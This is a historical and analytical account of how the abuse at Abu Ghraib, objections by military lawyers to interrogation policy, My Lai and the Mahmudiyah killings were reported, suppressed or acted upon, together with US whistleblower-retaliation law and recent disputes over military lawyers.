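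Major General Geoffrey Miller, who ran the prison at Guantánamo Bay, led the army's first review in early September. His team went to Iraq to find out how interrogators could get more intelligence. It said that detention should be humane, but it also wanted guards "actively engaged in setting the conditions" for successful questioning. Taguba thought this conflicted with army rules, which keep military police out of interrogations.

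In mid-October Red Cross delegates saw prisoners in Tier 1A held naked in empty, completely dark cells, reportedly for days. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. The intelligence officer in charge of interrogation told them this was "part of the process", in which prisoners earned back clothes, bedding and light by cooperating. The alarm had reached the officer who was running the practice and could have stopped it that day.

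Karpinski could also have acted, by inspecting the tier or calling in criminal investigators. The Army Inspector General later found evidence that she failed to respond properly to a Red Cross report about Abu Ghraib (*Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski*). Part of the problem was that two brigades shared the prison, one supplying guards and the other interrogators, so each could treat the tier as the other's responsibility.

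Major General Donald Ryder, the army's top military police officer, was in Iraq at the same time, reviewing the whole detention system at the request of Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the senior US commander there. Ryder's team worked from 13 October to 6 November and reported that no military police unit was deliberately using improper methods. Taguba later wrote that many of the abuses happened during or around Ryder's visit. *A Scandal Breaks* suggests that Ryder may have missed them because his assignment was to study the prison system's capabilities, not to inspect any one prison.

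Ryder's team also checked whether guards were helping to soften up prisoners for questioning. It objected to the practice but concluded that nobody had directed the brigade to adopt it. Taguba agreed that the brigade's commanders had received no such order, but found that interrogators were asking guards directly to do it. One guard, Sergeant Javal Davis, said the rules for the tier were "just word of mouth". A reviewer who compares written procedures with regulations will miss spoken instructions.

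The press also had the story by then. In mid-October Charles Hanley of the Associated Press asked the US command in Baghdad about mistreatment of prisoners and got no answer. On 1 November he published the accounts of half a dozen former prisoners, who corroborated one another's reports of beatings and harsh punishments at three prisons, including Abu Ghraib. *Missed Signals* (Ricchiardi 2004), an article on why the press was slow to cover the abuse, reports that few newspapers seem to have printed his story. One of the former prisoners had told Hanley that he wished somebody could "go take a picture of Camp Bucca".

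Guards took most of the infamous photographs at Abu Ghraib on 8 November, according to the Associated Press (2004). That was about three weeks after the Red Cross stopped its visit in protest, a week after Hanley's story and two days after Ryder's team finished.

### Darby's disc

Many people besides the guards in the pictures knew something about the abuse. Neil Wallin, a medic, noticed that some new male prisoners had to wear women's underwear, and thought the purpose was to break them down. When asked why he had not told his superiors, Davis said he assumed that someone would have spoken up if the treatment broke the rules, and that military intelligence seemed to approve of it. Other witnesses may have reasoned the same way, and if so, having more witnesses would not have made a report much more likely.

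On 13 January 2004 Specialist Joseph Darby of the 372nd gave army criminal investigators, anonymously at first, a disc of the photographs he had received from Charles Graner, a guard who appeared in them. Within three days the command in Baghdad announced an investigation, and on the fourth day it suspended the commanders of Darby's company and battalion. On 19 January Sanchez asked for a wider inquiry into the police brigade. Criminal investigators interviewed more than 50 people, and several suspects confessed.

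Darby's alarm was much easier to verify than the Red Cross's or Hanley's, because an investigator could look at the disc without having to decide whether to believe a prisoner.

### Three months with little public notice

The announcement of 16 January was one paragraph long and did not name the prison or mention photographs. The New York Times gave it 367 words on page 7, and the Washington Post and USA Today printed nothing about it. Leonard Downie, the Post's executive editor, told Ricchiardi that the military had made it sound as innocent as possible.

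Hanley also told Mitchell (2004), in *Where Was Press When 1st Iraq Prison Allegations Arose?*, that his own story was neglected because it had not begun with a handout from an official source. But the January story did begin with one and fared little better.

Taguba took charge of the wider inquiry on 31 January. Sanchez had asked for an investigation of the brigade's work from 1 November onwards, which would have left out the October abuses and the Red Cross visit, but Taguba covered October too. He found "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses" and rejected Ryder's conclusion about the guards' role in interrogation. He also accepted the statements of 13 prisoners as credible, because they were clear and other witnesses supported them. Prisoners had been telling the Red Cross about abuse for months, but Taguba also had soldiers' confessions and the pictures as evidence.

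Taguba briefed Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the commander who had appointed him, on 3 March, and McKiernan approved the findings in early April. The army kept the report secret. Taguba left the photographs out of it, partly to protect the coming trials.

Senior civilians were warned separately. In February the Red Cross gave its full report to Sanchez and to Paul Bremer, who headed the occupation government. The correspondence in Santos (2004), *ICRC Report on Detainees in Iraq*, shows that State Department officials were emailing one another copies by 5 March. Any of these officials could have pressed for a public account, and the Red Cross could have published its report.

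The ICRC did not publish its findings because governments let its delegates into prisons on condition that the findings stay confidential. Pierre Krähenbühl, its director of operations, defended the rule at a press conference that the ICRC's *Iraq* (2004) summarises. The organisation had visited 469,648 detainees in about 80 countries the year before. Confidentiality also meant that officials who ignored a Red Cross report had little reason to fear that anyone else would read it.

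### The broadcast, the leaks and the hearings

On 28 April CBS showed the photographs on *60 Minutes II*. It had held the story for two weeks at the request of General Richard Myers, the country's most senior officer. Two days later The New Yorker published online an article by Seymour Hersh, who had obtained Taguba's secret report. In two further articles Hersh traced the abuse to a covert interrogation programme and to a decision by Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, to expand it. On 7 May the Wall Street Journal printed long extracts from a leaked copy of the Red Cross report.

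Rumsfeld testified before the armed services committees of both houses that day. He apologised to the victims and said he had failed to see how important it was to tell the president and Congress about the abuse. On 11 May Taguba told the Senate committee that he had found a failure of leadership, but no policy or direct order to abuse prisoners. Congress had begun its public questioning less than two weeks after the broadcast and nearly four months after Darby's report.

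### Whether the photographs made the difference

Several reports of the abuse appeared before the public saw the photographs. *Abu Ghraib Time Line* (Cirillo and Ricchiardi, 2004) lists them in order. After Hanley's story and the January notice, CNN reported on 21 January that soldiers had reportedly posed for photographs with partly undressed prisoners, and that the investigation centred on Abu Ghraib. On 3 March the online magazine Salon described allegations of beatings and sexual humiliation there. On 20 March the army announced criminal charges against six soldiers. None of this caused a scandal, not even CNN's report, which described the photographs without showing them.

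Editors blamed their own judgement as well as the lack of pictures. Bill Keller of the New York Times told Ricchiardi that the pictures were "what did it", but said newspapers should not need visual drama to pay attention. Loren Jenkins of National Public Radio said his reporters had heard about mistreatment but could not easily verify it. The photographs proved to journalists that the abuse had happened, as they had to the army's investigators.

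It is less clear that the army needed the photographs to act. At Camp Bucca, soldiers reported other soldiers and criminal charges followed, and Taguba mentions no photographs in that case. The army may have acted on Darby's report partly because he was a soldier. But he brought both a soldier's word and the photographs, so the evidence doesn't allow a firm answer.

The public learned what was in Taguba's report two days after the broadcast, so it is unclear whether the report alone would have caused a scandal. It mattered most to the question of who was to blame. The best-known pictures showed low-ranking guards, while Taguba described interrogators asking for prisoners to be prepared for questioning, a company with no training in running a prison, and commanders who had ignored an earlier case. Hersh quoted a former intelligence official who said that, within days of the first reports,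 the authorities had decided to prosecute the enlisted soldiers in the photographs and nobody higher. The official was a single anonymous source, but the prosecutions went much as he described.

### Who paid for it

Military courts convicted eleven soldiers, none above the rank of staff sergeant. Of the people listed below, only the three enlisted soldiers went to prison.

| Person | Rank and role in 2003 | Outcome |
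|---|---|---|
| Lynndie England | Private first class, appeared in the photographs | Three years in prison |
| Charles Graner | Specialist, guard in Tier 1A | Ten years in prison |
| Ivan Frederick | Staff sergeant, guard in Tier 1A | Eight years in prison |
| Steven Jordan | Lieutenant colonel, interrogation centre | Acquitted of charges over the abuse |
| Thomas Pappas | Colonel, commander of the intelligence brigade | Reprimand and fine, no trial |
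| Janis Karpinski | Brigadier general, commander of the police brigade | Demotion to colonel, no trial |
| Ricardo Sanchez | Lieutenant general, senior commander in Iraq | Army inspector general cleared him |

President Bush called the abuse "the wrongdoing of a few", according to The Irish Times' *Abuse of Iraqi prisoners 'systematic'*, while Krähenbühl called it a pattern and a system. In July 2004 the army's inspector general studied 94 cases of abuse and concluded that all were aberrations. *Bad Apples—or Bad Policy* reports that this finding relieved some members of Congress.

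During that inspection, the Army Inspector General's team in Iraq and Afghanistan found no incident that soldiers had not already reported through the chain of command. Another team, which visited units recently home from Iraq, heard five new allegations, perhaps because soldiers spoke more freely once they were home.

The inquiry that went furthest up the chain of command reported more than four and a half years after the broadcast. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry Into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) concluded that the abuse could not simply be blamed on "a few bad apples". It found that senior officials had asked for information on aggressive techniques, redefined the law over the objections of some military lawyers to make the techniques look legal, and authorised their use. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the committee, released the full report in April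 2009. In *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, Levin (2009) told the Senate that the claim that low-ranking soldiers had acted on their own was "simply false". Prosecutors charged none of the senior officials.

In 2008 Suhail Al Shimari and other former prisoners sued CACI, a company that supplied interrogators to the prison, under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over some violations of international law. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and cruel treatment and awarded three men $14 million each. According to Just Security, $11 million of each award was punitive.

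An appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in a different case that judges may not use the 1789 law to create new claims for violations of modern human rights. On 28 August the appeals court reversed itself and ordered the case dismissed, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains. On 30 November, the three men's lawyers announced in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that the men had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict.

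### Did the system work?

On 11 May 2004 Rumsfeld told Pentagon staff that "the military, not the media" had discovered and reported the abuse. This is a fair description of January to March, when a soldier reported his own company, investigators got confessions within weeks, and a general wrote a damning report about fellow officers. The army charged six soldiers 39 days before the broadcast.

The opposing case starts with the previous autumn, when Red Cross delegates saw naked prisoners in dark cells and told the officer responsible, three months before Darby came forward. The guards went on abusing prisoners until December. The army later learned of the photographs by luck, because the guards had recorded their own crimes and Graner had shared the pictures with somebody who objected.

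In its warning, though, the Red Cross mostly blamed interrogators and the soldiers who made arrests. Its delegates wrote that ill-treatment usually stopped once prisoners reached regular camps, where military police were strictly supervised. Investigators sent in October might have defended the dark cells as approved policy and left without learning what Graner and the others were doing at night.

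Even so, the failure in October seems more serious. The delegates had already done the hard part of raising an alarm by getting into the tier, seeing the treatment and telling someone with authority. The army then had about three weeks before 8 November to send criminal investigators to interview the prisoners and guards of one cell block, which would have taken very little effort.

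## Military lawyers who objected to interrogation policy, 2002 to 2005

Army lawyers in Washington reviewed a proposal for interrogations at Guantanamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba where the military held terrorism suspects. They advised in writing that depriving prisoners of light to make them talk was inhumane, and that stripping them might be. All four services asked for a closer legal review, but the defence secretary approved most of the proposal without one. Eleven months after the army lawyers gave their advice, Red Cross delegates found naked prisoners in dark cells at Abu Ghraib.

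### A lawyer inside the command

The senior judge advocate in a large US command, called the staff judge advocate, works for the commander day to day on matters such as targets, prisoners and discipline. But the army's professional rules define the client as the army, and they forbid lawyers to help a client commit a crime. Military law also lets staff judge advocates write directly to the top lawyer of their own service, without asking the commander.

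Judge advocates read plans, so unlike most people who raise alarms, they can object to an abuse before anyone commits it. But they usually object in secret, and usually to the people who want the plan.

### The request from Guantanamo

On 11 October 2002 Major General Michael Dunlavey, who ran interrogations at Guantanamo, asked Southern Command for permission to use 18 new techniques, divided into three categories. Category I consisted of yelling and deception. Category II included stress positions, hooding, 20-hour interrogations, removal of clothing and exploiting fears, such as a fear of dogs. Category III included making a prisoner believe that he or his family was about to die, and using a wet towel and dripping water to make him think he was suffocating. Several techniques came from a course that teaches American troops to resist illegal interrogation. The Senate Armed Services Committee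 later traced what happened to Dunlavey's request.

Dunlavey's staff judge advocate, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, wrote the legal brief over a holiday weekend. She found the techniques lawful but noted that some would count as assault under military law, and suggested that commanders give interrogators permission or immunity in advance. The Marine Corps replied that it knew of no authority that would let a commander do this. Beaver told the committee that she had asked Southern Command's lawyer for help, got no comments before she submitted the brief, and expected more senior lawyers to do a fuller review.

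Unlike the lawyers who disagreed with her, Beaver worked for the general who wanted approval. This let her see the plan early, but it probably also made the plan harder for her to oppose. According to the minutes of a meeting on 2 October, she suggested curbing the harsher methods while the Red Cross was visiting.

The services sent their comments in early November. The Air Force thought some techniques could count as torture under federal law. The Marine Corps warned that interrogators could face prosecution. Army lawyers said the death threats and the wet towel appeared to violate the torture statute. The Navy supported new techniques in principle but asked for a more detailed review.

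Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to General Myers, began that review. She told the committee that Myers ordered her to stop because William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, was worried that people would see the request and the services' analysis of it. Myers and Haynes did not remember this but did not dispute her account. She said it was the only time anyone had told her to stop analysing a request.

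On 27 November Haynes sent Rumsfeld a one-page memo recommending 15 of the 18 techniques. Beaver's was the only written legal opinion he could cite in support. Rumsfeld signed on 2 December and added a note asking why interrogators could make prisoners stand for only four hours when he stood for eight to ten hours a day. Lawyers had seen the danger and reported it to the Pentagon, but the alarm chain broke when Myers stopped the officer who was checking whether they were right.

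### Mora's protests

Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, was a civilian with no responsibility for Guantanamo. A Navy captain had reviewed the request in November, but it never reached Mora or Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, the Navy's top uniformed lawyer. Mora's *Statement for the Record* (2004), a memo for the Navy's inspector general, gives a day-by-day account of what he did once he found out.

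On 17 December 2002 David Brant, who directed the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, told Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, that interrogators at Guantánamo were abusing prisoners. Brant's agents there had not seen the abuse, but they had heard about it from people who took part and had read interrogation logs in a database. The next day the agency's chief psychologist, Michael Gelles, warned Mora about what he called "force drift". If a prisoner ordered to stand lies down, interrogators need force to get him up again. Once they have used some force and believe it works, they tend to use more, and without a firm limit they can end up torturing him.

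The army's general counsel then showed Mora the approval that Rumsfeld had signed, and told him that the army's lawyers had tried to stop it but had been advised not to question it further. On 20 December Mora took his objections to Haynes. He asked how long interrogators could keep a man in total darkness, and whether exploiting a phobia could mean shutting him in a coffin. He argued that the approval set no boundary, so interrogators could combine permitted techniques until they amounted to torture. Haynes promised to think about it. Mora left for a family holiday, confident that the Pentagon would correct what he took to be an oversight.

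On 6 January Brant told Mora that the mistreatment was continuing. Mora looked for allies, including the under secretary of the Navy and an assistant to Rumsfeld, and saw Haynes again on 9 January. On 15 January he gave Haynes an unsigned memo that called the worst techniques torture, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld was suspending them. Haynes handed the draft back at a meeting later that day and said the suspension was coming. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval 44 days after giving it.

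Mora wrote this account in July 2004, when the Abu Ghraib scandal had made early objectors look wise, but the Senate committee later accepted its main points. It is less certain that his threat to sign caused the reversal, since Haynes had told him on 10 January that changes might come the following week. But in November Haynes had apparently wanted to keep the services' written objections from circulating, and he acted within hours when Mora was about to sign another, making it an official record that a defence lawyer or senator could find later.

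### The working group

Two days after the suspension, Haynes set up a working group under Mary Walker, the Air Force's general counsel, to recommend new rules. Its members included the services' top lawyers, civilian and uniformed. They learned early on that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, would write an opinion that they had to treat as definitive. John Yoo was the opinion's main author. Mora thought it authorised cruel treatment and gave the president almost unlimited power over interrogation. When his staff tried to add an analysis of the constitutional ban on cruel punishment, Walker objected and told Mora she believed Haynes also disagreed with him.

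The uniformed lawyers objected in memos to Walker, which appear in full in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2006* (2005).

| Author | Date in 2003 | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Major General Jack Rives, Air Force | 5 and 6 February | Several techniques were assault on their face, and a later administration might prosecute |
| Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, Navy | 6 February and 13 March | Americans might reject the practices even if they were legal; all the services thought one technique was torture |
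| Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler, Marine Corps | 27 February | The Justice Department did not represent the services, and its opinion ignored military law |
| Major General Thomas Romig, Army | 3 March | Soldiers obeying orders would rely on a defence that courts might reject |

The memos were more deferential than their later reputation suggests. Rives accepted that the Justice Department's opinion "[was] to be followed", and mainly wanted the report to call it contentious. Lohr wrote in February that the torture statute and the Geneva Conventions did not apply to these prisoners, and then asked whether the policy was the "right thing" for American troops. The lawyers mostly asked Walker to make sure that Haynes and Rumsfeld knew about the risks.

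Mora planned to register his dissent when the group circulated its final report for clearance. The group finished the report in April 2003, and officials briefed it to the commanders of Southern Command and Guantanamo, but nobody sent it to Mora. He assumed that the group had never finished, and learned otherwise in May 2004 after he heard people refer to the report in televised hearings on Abu Ghraib.

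In May 2004 Hersh reported that a group of senior judge advocates had already gone outside the government in 2003, twice visiting Scott Horton, who then chaired the New York City bar association's human rights committee. They wanted the association to challenge the administration over detention and interrogation, and according to Horton they warned that abuse was going to happen. Hersh did not name the officers, so the account depends on Horton. A bar association can publish legal opinions but has no right to read classified documents or inspect cells.

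### Publication and a new law

The public learned of the dispute in stages. In June 2004, after the Abu Ghraib photographs, the government released some of the interrogation papers that the National Security Archive lists, but the lawyers' memos stayed secret. Senators Lindsey Graham, Carl Levin and John McCain asked for the memos that October. Graham, who had been an Air Force lawyer, entered them in the Senate record on 25 July 2005, nearly two and a half years after Rives wrote the earliest one. Mora's account came out in February 2006 in *The Memo* (Mayer, 2006), a New Yorker article.

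Graham used the memos to support two proposals by McCain, one that would limit the Defense Department to the techniques in the Army Field Manual and another that would ban cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody. Graham said he had asked interrogators at Guantanamo whether the manual lacked anything they needed, and they had said no.

Congress passed both proposals in December 2005 as part of the Detainee Treatment Act. But the manual did not bind the CIA, and President Bush said when he signed the act that he would interpret the ban consistently with his powers as commander in chief. The act also gave interrogators a defence if they had not known that an officially authorised practice was unlawful, and made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in that defence. The defence is fair to a young interrogator, but it also gives anyone planning abuse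 more reason to seek a permissive legal opinion.

### What the objections changed

The clearest gain was at Guantanamo, where interrogators used only Category I techniques on Mohammed al-Khatani after 15 January 2003. They suspected him of planning to join the September 11 hijackers, and had been using harsher methods on him since November 2002, before Rumsfeld signed any approval.

Mora believed that abuse at the base had stopped for good, because Brant's agency brought him no more reports. But the Senate committee describes a later interrogation of another prisoner, Slahi. The plan for it was modelled on Khatani's, and interrogators began to carry it out before they had approval. Mora had learned of the first abuses through investigators who happened to hear about them, so their later silence was weak evidence that nothing was happening.

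The suspension also came too late to stop the techniques from spreading. American forces in Afghanistan had already obtained the Guantanamo list. On 24 January 2003 a military lawyer there reported in a memo that interrogators had used some of the harsher techniques before the suspension. The memo also recommended five more, including stripping prisoners and frightening them with muzzled dogs. A special operations task force in Iraq later adopted the Afghan policy.

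Elisa Massimino of the campaign group Human Rights First said in 2005 that the abuses at Guantanamo, in Iraq and in Afghanistan could have been avoided if leaders had listened to the uniformed lawyers. That is plausible for the use of nakedness, dogs and stress positions, which officials had authorised in one place or another, but doubtful for the abuses that guards at Abu Ghraib devised themselves, which no lawyer had reviewed.

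### Whether lawyers should stand in the way

On 6 February 2003, Yoo told Mora why he disagreed with the objectors. Mora asked whether the president could order torture. Yoo said yes, and added that his own job was to state the law, whereas Mora was expressing a view about policy. Mora asked where he could discuss the policy. Yoo said he did not know, but suggested the Pentagon.

This argument has some merit. Lohr's question about the "right thing" is not a legal one, and it is for an elected president rather than an admiral to answer. A judge advocate who uses legal review to stall a lawful policy is shirking in Feaver's sense. Senator John Warner made a related point in 2005 when he proposed that the defence secretary set the rules for interrogation, because the secretary heads the department and is accountable to Congress. Delay also has drawbacks, and Haynes told the Senate committee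 that the Pentagon's leaders thought the October request was taking too long.

The lawyers asked for a review, and then for a few paragraphs warning Rumsfeld that courts and other countries might disagree. They had no veto and did not ask for one. Civilian leaders are more likely to make a wrong decision if their staff keep objections from them, even if the decision is theirs to make. McCain replied to Warner that leaving the rules to the secretary had caused the trouble.

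Yoo's division between law and policy also depends on his being right about the law, and the Justice Department later withdrew his opinion. Romig pointed out that if Yoo was wrong, the soldiers who relied on his opinion would face the courts.

Haynes also told Mora that some officials thought the techniques were necessary to get information from a few important prisoners. Khatani's case gives that argument little support. In April 2003, three months after the harsh methods ended, Guantanamo's commander reported that interrogators attributed his cooperation to a failed polygraph test, news that other prisoners were talking, and the hope of going home. The earlier treatment may have worn him down, but the interrogators did not cite it.

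### Dismissals and boat strikes since 2025

Since October 2004 the law has forbidden anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with judge advocates' independent legal advice, but it does not stop a defence secretary from replacing them. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. A lawyer in Lohr's or Romig's position now knows that their job may depend on their advice. A new appointee might still give honest advice, but outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable opinion from a lawyer whose predecessor was dismissed this way.

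The administration has also moved dozens of judge advocates to temporary work as immigration judges and special attorneys. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress dropped a proposed limit on the practice. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, who held the post that Dalton had in 2002, announced his retirement nearly a year early, citing personal reasons. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) quotes current and former officials who call his early retirement a departure from precedent and part of a worrying pattern, though this does not prove that anyone forced him out.

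In November 2025 NBC News reported, citing six unnamed people, that before the first strike on suspected drug boats, Southern Command's senior lawyer had advised that the campaign could amount to extrajudicial killing and expose troops to prosecution. More senior officials, including lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him, according to NBC. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. The advice does not appear to be public, so the report remains unconfirmed. If it is true, much of the 2003 dispute has recurred in the same command and the same Justice Department office, this time over killing. According to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), the strikes had killed more than 220 people by August 2026.

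Consulting a lawyer does not in itself provide a check on a commander. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley sought advice from Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command, before ordering the second strike of 2 September 2025, which killed survivors of the first. The inspector general's review of the strikes does not address their legality, so such private advice is one of the few internal tests of whether they are lawful.

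Rives warned in 2003 that nobody could predict how future administrations would view what interrogators had done. Maurer (2026), a retired judge advocate who considers the boat strikes illegal, raises the same prospect for them. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* discusses how a future administration could decide whom to prosecute and why the choice would be difficult.

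## Service members who report wrongdoing, and retaliation against them

A private who objects to a murder, unlike a lawyer who objects to a plan in a memo, has to accuse armed people he lives with. Since 1988, the Military Whistleblower Protection Act has forbidden commanders to punish American service members for reporting wrongdoing through approved channels. The best-known report of a massacre by American soldiers came twenty years before the law.

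### My Lai

On the morning of 16 March 1968 an army helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, flew low over My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam, and saw American infantry killing unarmed villagers, most of them women, children and old men. The soldiers belonged to Charlie Company, part of the Americal Division. The army later estimated that they killed 347 people, and the memorial at the site lists 504.

Thompson landed between the soldiers and some villagers hiding in a bunker. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers, and called in other helicopters to fly the group to safety. Back at base he reported the killings to his commander, Major Frederic Watke, and other airmen supported him. Watke told the officer in charge of the operation, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, and Charlie Company soon received an order to stop. Thompson's report probably saved lives that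 morning, but the public heard nothing about the killings for twenty months.

By the next day the report had reached Major General Samuel Koster, who commanded the division. Koster had already cancelled an order for Charlie Company to go back and count the dead. He left the inquiry to Colonel Oran Henderson, whose brigade had carried out the operation. Henderson interviewed Thompson, then asked a group of the company's soldiers together whether they had seen anything wrong, and got almost no answer. In April he reported that 20 civilians had died by accident and that Vietnamese accusations of a massacre were propaganda. The first three links of the alarm chain had worked, since a witness reported the killings within hours and a general knew within a day. The last link failed because the officers who had to confirm the report would also have had to answer for the killings.

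Ron Ridenhour, a soldier in the same brigade, heard about My Lai from friends who had been there, and spent the rest of his tour quietly collecting their accounts. On 29 March 1969, out of the army and home in Arizona, he sent a letter to about thirty officials, including President Nixon and members of Congress. It named soldiers and places that investigators could check. The army's inspector general sent an officer to find the witnesses, and on 5 September the army charged Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, with murder.

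The army's brief announcement of the charge attracted almost no attention, much like its notice about Abu Ghraib in January 2004. Seymour Hersh, then a freelance reporter, followed a tip, found Calley and published the story on 13 November 1969. A week later the Cleveland Plain Dealer printed photographs of the dead that an army photographer, Ronald Haeberle, had taken with his own camera.

The army then asked Lieutenant General William Peers to find out how the killings had stayed hidden. His inquiry interviewed about 400 witnesses in less than four months and concluded that officers at every level of the division had helped suppress the truth, some without meaning to. The army charged 14 officers over the cover-up but court-martialed only Henderson, who was acquitted. Koster lost a rank and a medal. Calley received a life sentence for murdering 22 villagers and served about three and a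 half years, mostly under house arrest. The army convicted nobody else, and it kept Peers's report secret until 1974.

Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought Thompson was the one who deserved punishment, for turning guns on fellow Americans. In 1998 the army gave Thompson a medal for his conduct at My Lai.

### What the whistleblower law covers

The 1988 law might have protected Thompson from a vengeful commander, but it would not have made Henderson a better investigator. It mainly protects people who report wrongdoing and has much less to do with how their reports are handled.

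Section 1034 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code now prohibits retaliatory personnel actions against service members for protected communications. Nobody may restrict a service member's lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general. Reports to anyone else are protected only if the member reasonably believes they show something seriously wrong, such as a violation of law, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety. The recipient must also be on a list that includes the chain of command, military police and auditors, courts, and anyone else whom regulations designate. The reporter's motive does not matter. Journalists are not on the list, so the law does not protect a soldier who goes to the press.

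Under the law, retaliation means taking or threatening an unfavourable personnel action, or withholding a favourable one, because a member reported something, was preparing to, or seemed to be doing either. It also includes opening an investigation out of spite, and a superior's failure to act when they know that subordinates are harassing the reporter. The U.S. Code separately makes deliberate retaliation a crime under military law.

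A service member who suffers retaliation has a year to complain to the inspector general of the Pentagon or of their own service. The investigators must come from outside the immediate chain of command of both the member and the accused. They first decide whether the evidence justifies a full investigation. If they take longer than 180 days, they must notify the member and Congress.

To uphold a complaint they have to work through four questions, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in *Protecting Military Whistleblowers*.

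1. Did the member make a protected communication, or did somebody think so?
2. Did somebody then take or threaten an unfavourable action, or withhold a favourable one?
3. Did the person responsible know or suspect that the member had reported?
4. Would that person have taken the same action anyway?

The complaint succeeds only if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. Investigators can usually answer the first three questions from emails and dates. For the fourth, they have to imagine what the commander would have done if the soldier had kept quiet.

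An inspector general cannot order a remedy. The inspector general's report goes to the secretary of the service, who decides whether retaliation took place and, if it did, can correct the member's record and discipline the offender. If the secretary cannot make the correction directly, the service has to help the member apply to a board that can.

In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general upheld a reprisal allegation in the case of an Army Reserve colonel who had lost duties at the Army War College after writing to members of Congress. According to the DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025), a civilian employee had expressed "retaliatory animus" about the colonel's messages. Few people who retaliate are likely to leave such useful evidence on the fourth question.

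### Why most complaints fail

The Pentagon's inspector general completed 16 investigations of misconduct by senior officials, reprisal, and restrictions on reporting in the six months to September 2025 (DoD OIG, *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, 2025). It completed another 15 in the next six months (DoW OIG, *Semiannual Report to the Congress*, 2026). These totals exclude cases that the services' own inspectors general investigate. By comparison, the Pentagon's office received 1,680 complaints of reprisal or restriction in one reporting period in 2021 and closed 1,676, according to Whistleblower Network News.

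The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported that inspectors general sided with less than 10% of military complainants in fiscal 2011.

Reprisal investigations often take a long time. *Whistleblower Protection* (2016), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that cases closed in fiscal 2013 and 2014 took 526 days on average, although the Pentagon requires them to be finished within 180. A later GAO review, summarised by Whistleblower Network News, found that the average for military and contractor reprisal cases rose from 394 days in 2017 to 541 in 2018. About 85% of the investigations that the Pentagon inspector general's office closed in 2018 missed its timeliness goals, although GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) also found that inspectors general generally met their goals for quality. After 541 days, a soldier who complained at the start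 of a one-year deployment has been home for about six months, and the commander may well have moved to another job.

It is tempting to read the low success rate as proof that most complaints are baseless, or that the system is rigged. The rate cannot settle the question. If investigators never uphold a false complaint, then

share upheld = share of complaints that are true × share of true complaints that investigators uphold.

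If investigators uphold 10% of retaliation complaints, it could be that 10% are true and investigators uphold them all, or that half are true and investigators uphold one in five of those. In the second case, 40 of every 100 complainants suffered retaliation but their complaints were not upheld.

Some complaints of retaliation are likely to be weak. A soldier about to be discharged for missing duty can easily write to an inspector general first, and the discharge will then look like revenge. Other soldiers may in good faith mistake a deserved bad evaluation for punishment.

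There are equally good reasons to doubt the test. Commanders write the evaluations and keep the disciplinary files, and almost every soldier has a late arrival or a failed inspection on record, so a commander who wants an innocent explanation can usually find one. GAO found that cases closed without action against supervisors most often because investigators thought the commander would have done the same thing anyway (Government Executive, 2015). It also found that the Pentagon had no formal process to ensure effective oversight of the services' investigations. Jon Rymer, the inspector general at the time, accepted the criticisms but complained that GAO had left out his office's progress.

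Federal civilian employees face an easier test. Their agency must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have acted the same way without the employee's report, while investigators in military cases only weigh which answer is more likely. If investigators think there is a 60% chance that a commander would have blocked a soldier's promotion anyway, the soldier loses. A civilian with the same evidence would probably win, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing. Time, citing POGO, reported that the military standard makes reprisal harder to establish.

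New investigators could re-examine a random sample of rejected military complaints under the civilian burden of proof. If they upheld many of them, that would show that outcomes depend heavily on the burden of proof. If they upheld hardly any, commanders who say the complaints are weak would have a much better case. The study would not cover soldiers who never complained.

### Mahmudiyah

On 12 March 2006 soldiers from a platoon of the 101st Airborne Division left their checkpoint near Mahmudiyah, south of Baghdad, and went to the home of a 14-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamza al-Janabi. They raped and murdered her, and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. American soldiers who came to the house afterwards blamed insurgents.

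The day after the murders, one of the killers, Private Steven Green, confessed to Sergeant Anthony Yribe, who did not report it. In May the army discharged Green for a personality disorder, without knowing what he had done. In June insurgents killed three men from the same platoon, two of them after capturing them. Afterward, Yribe told Private First Class Justin Watt about Green. Watt, who had not been at the house, coaxed more of the story out of another soldier and then had to decide whom to tell.

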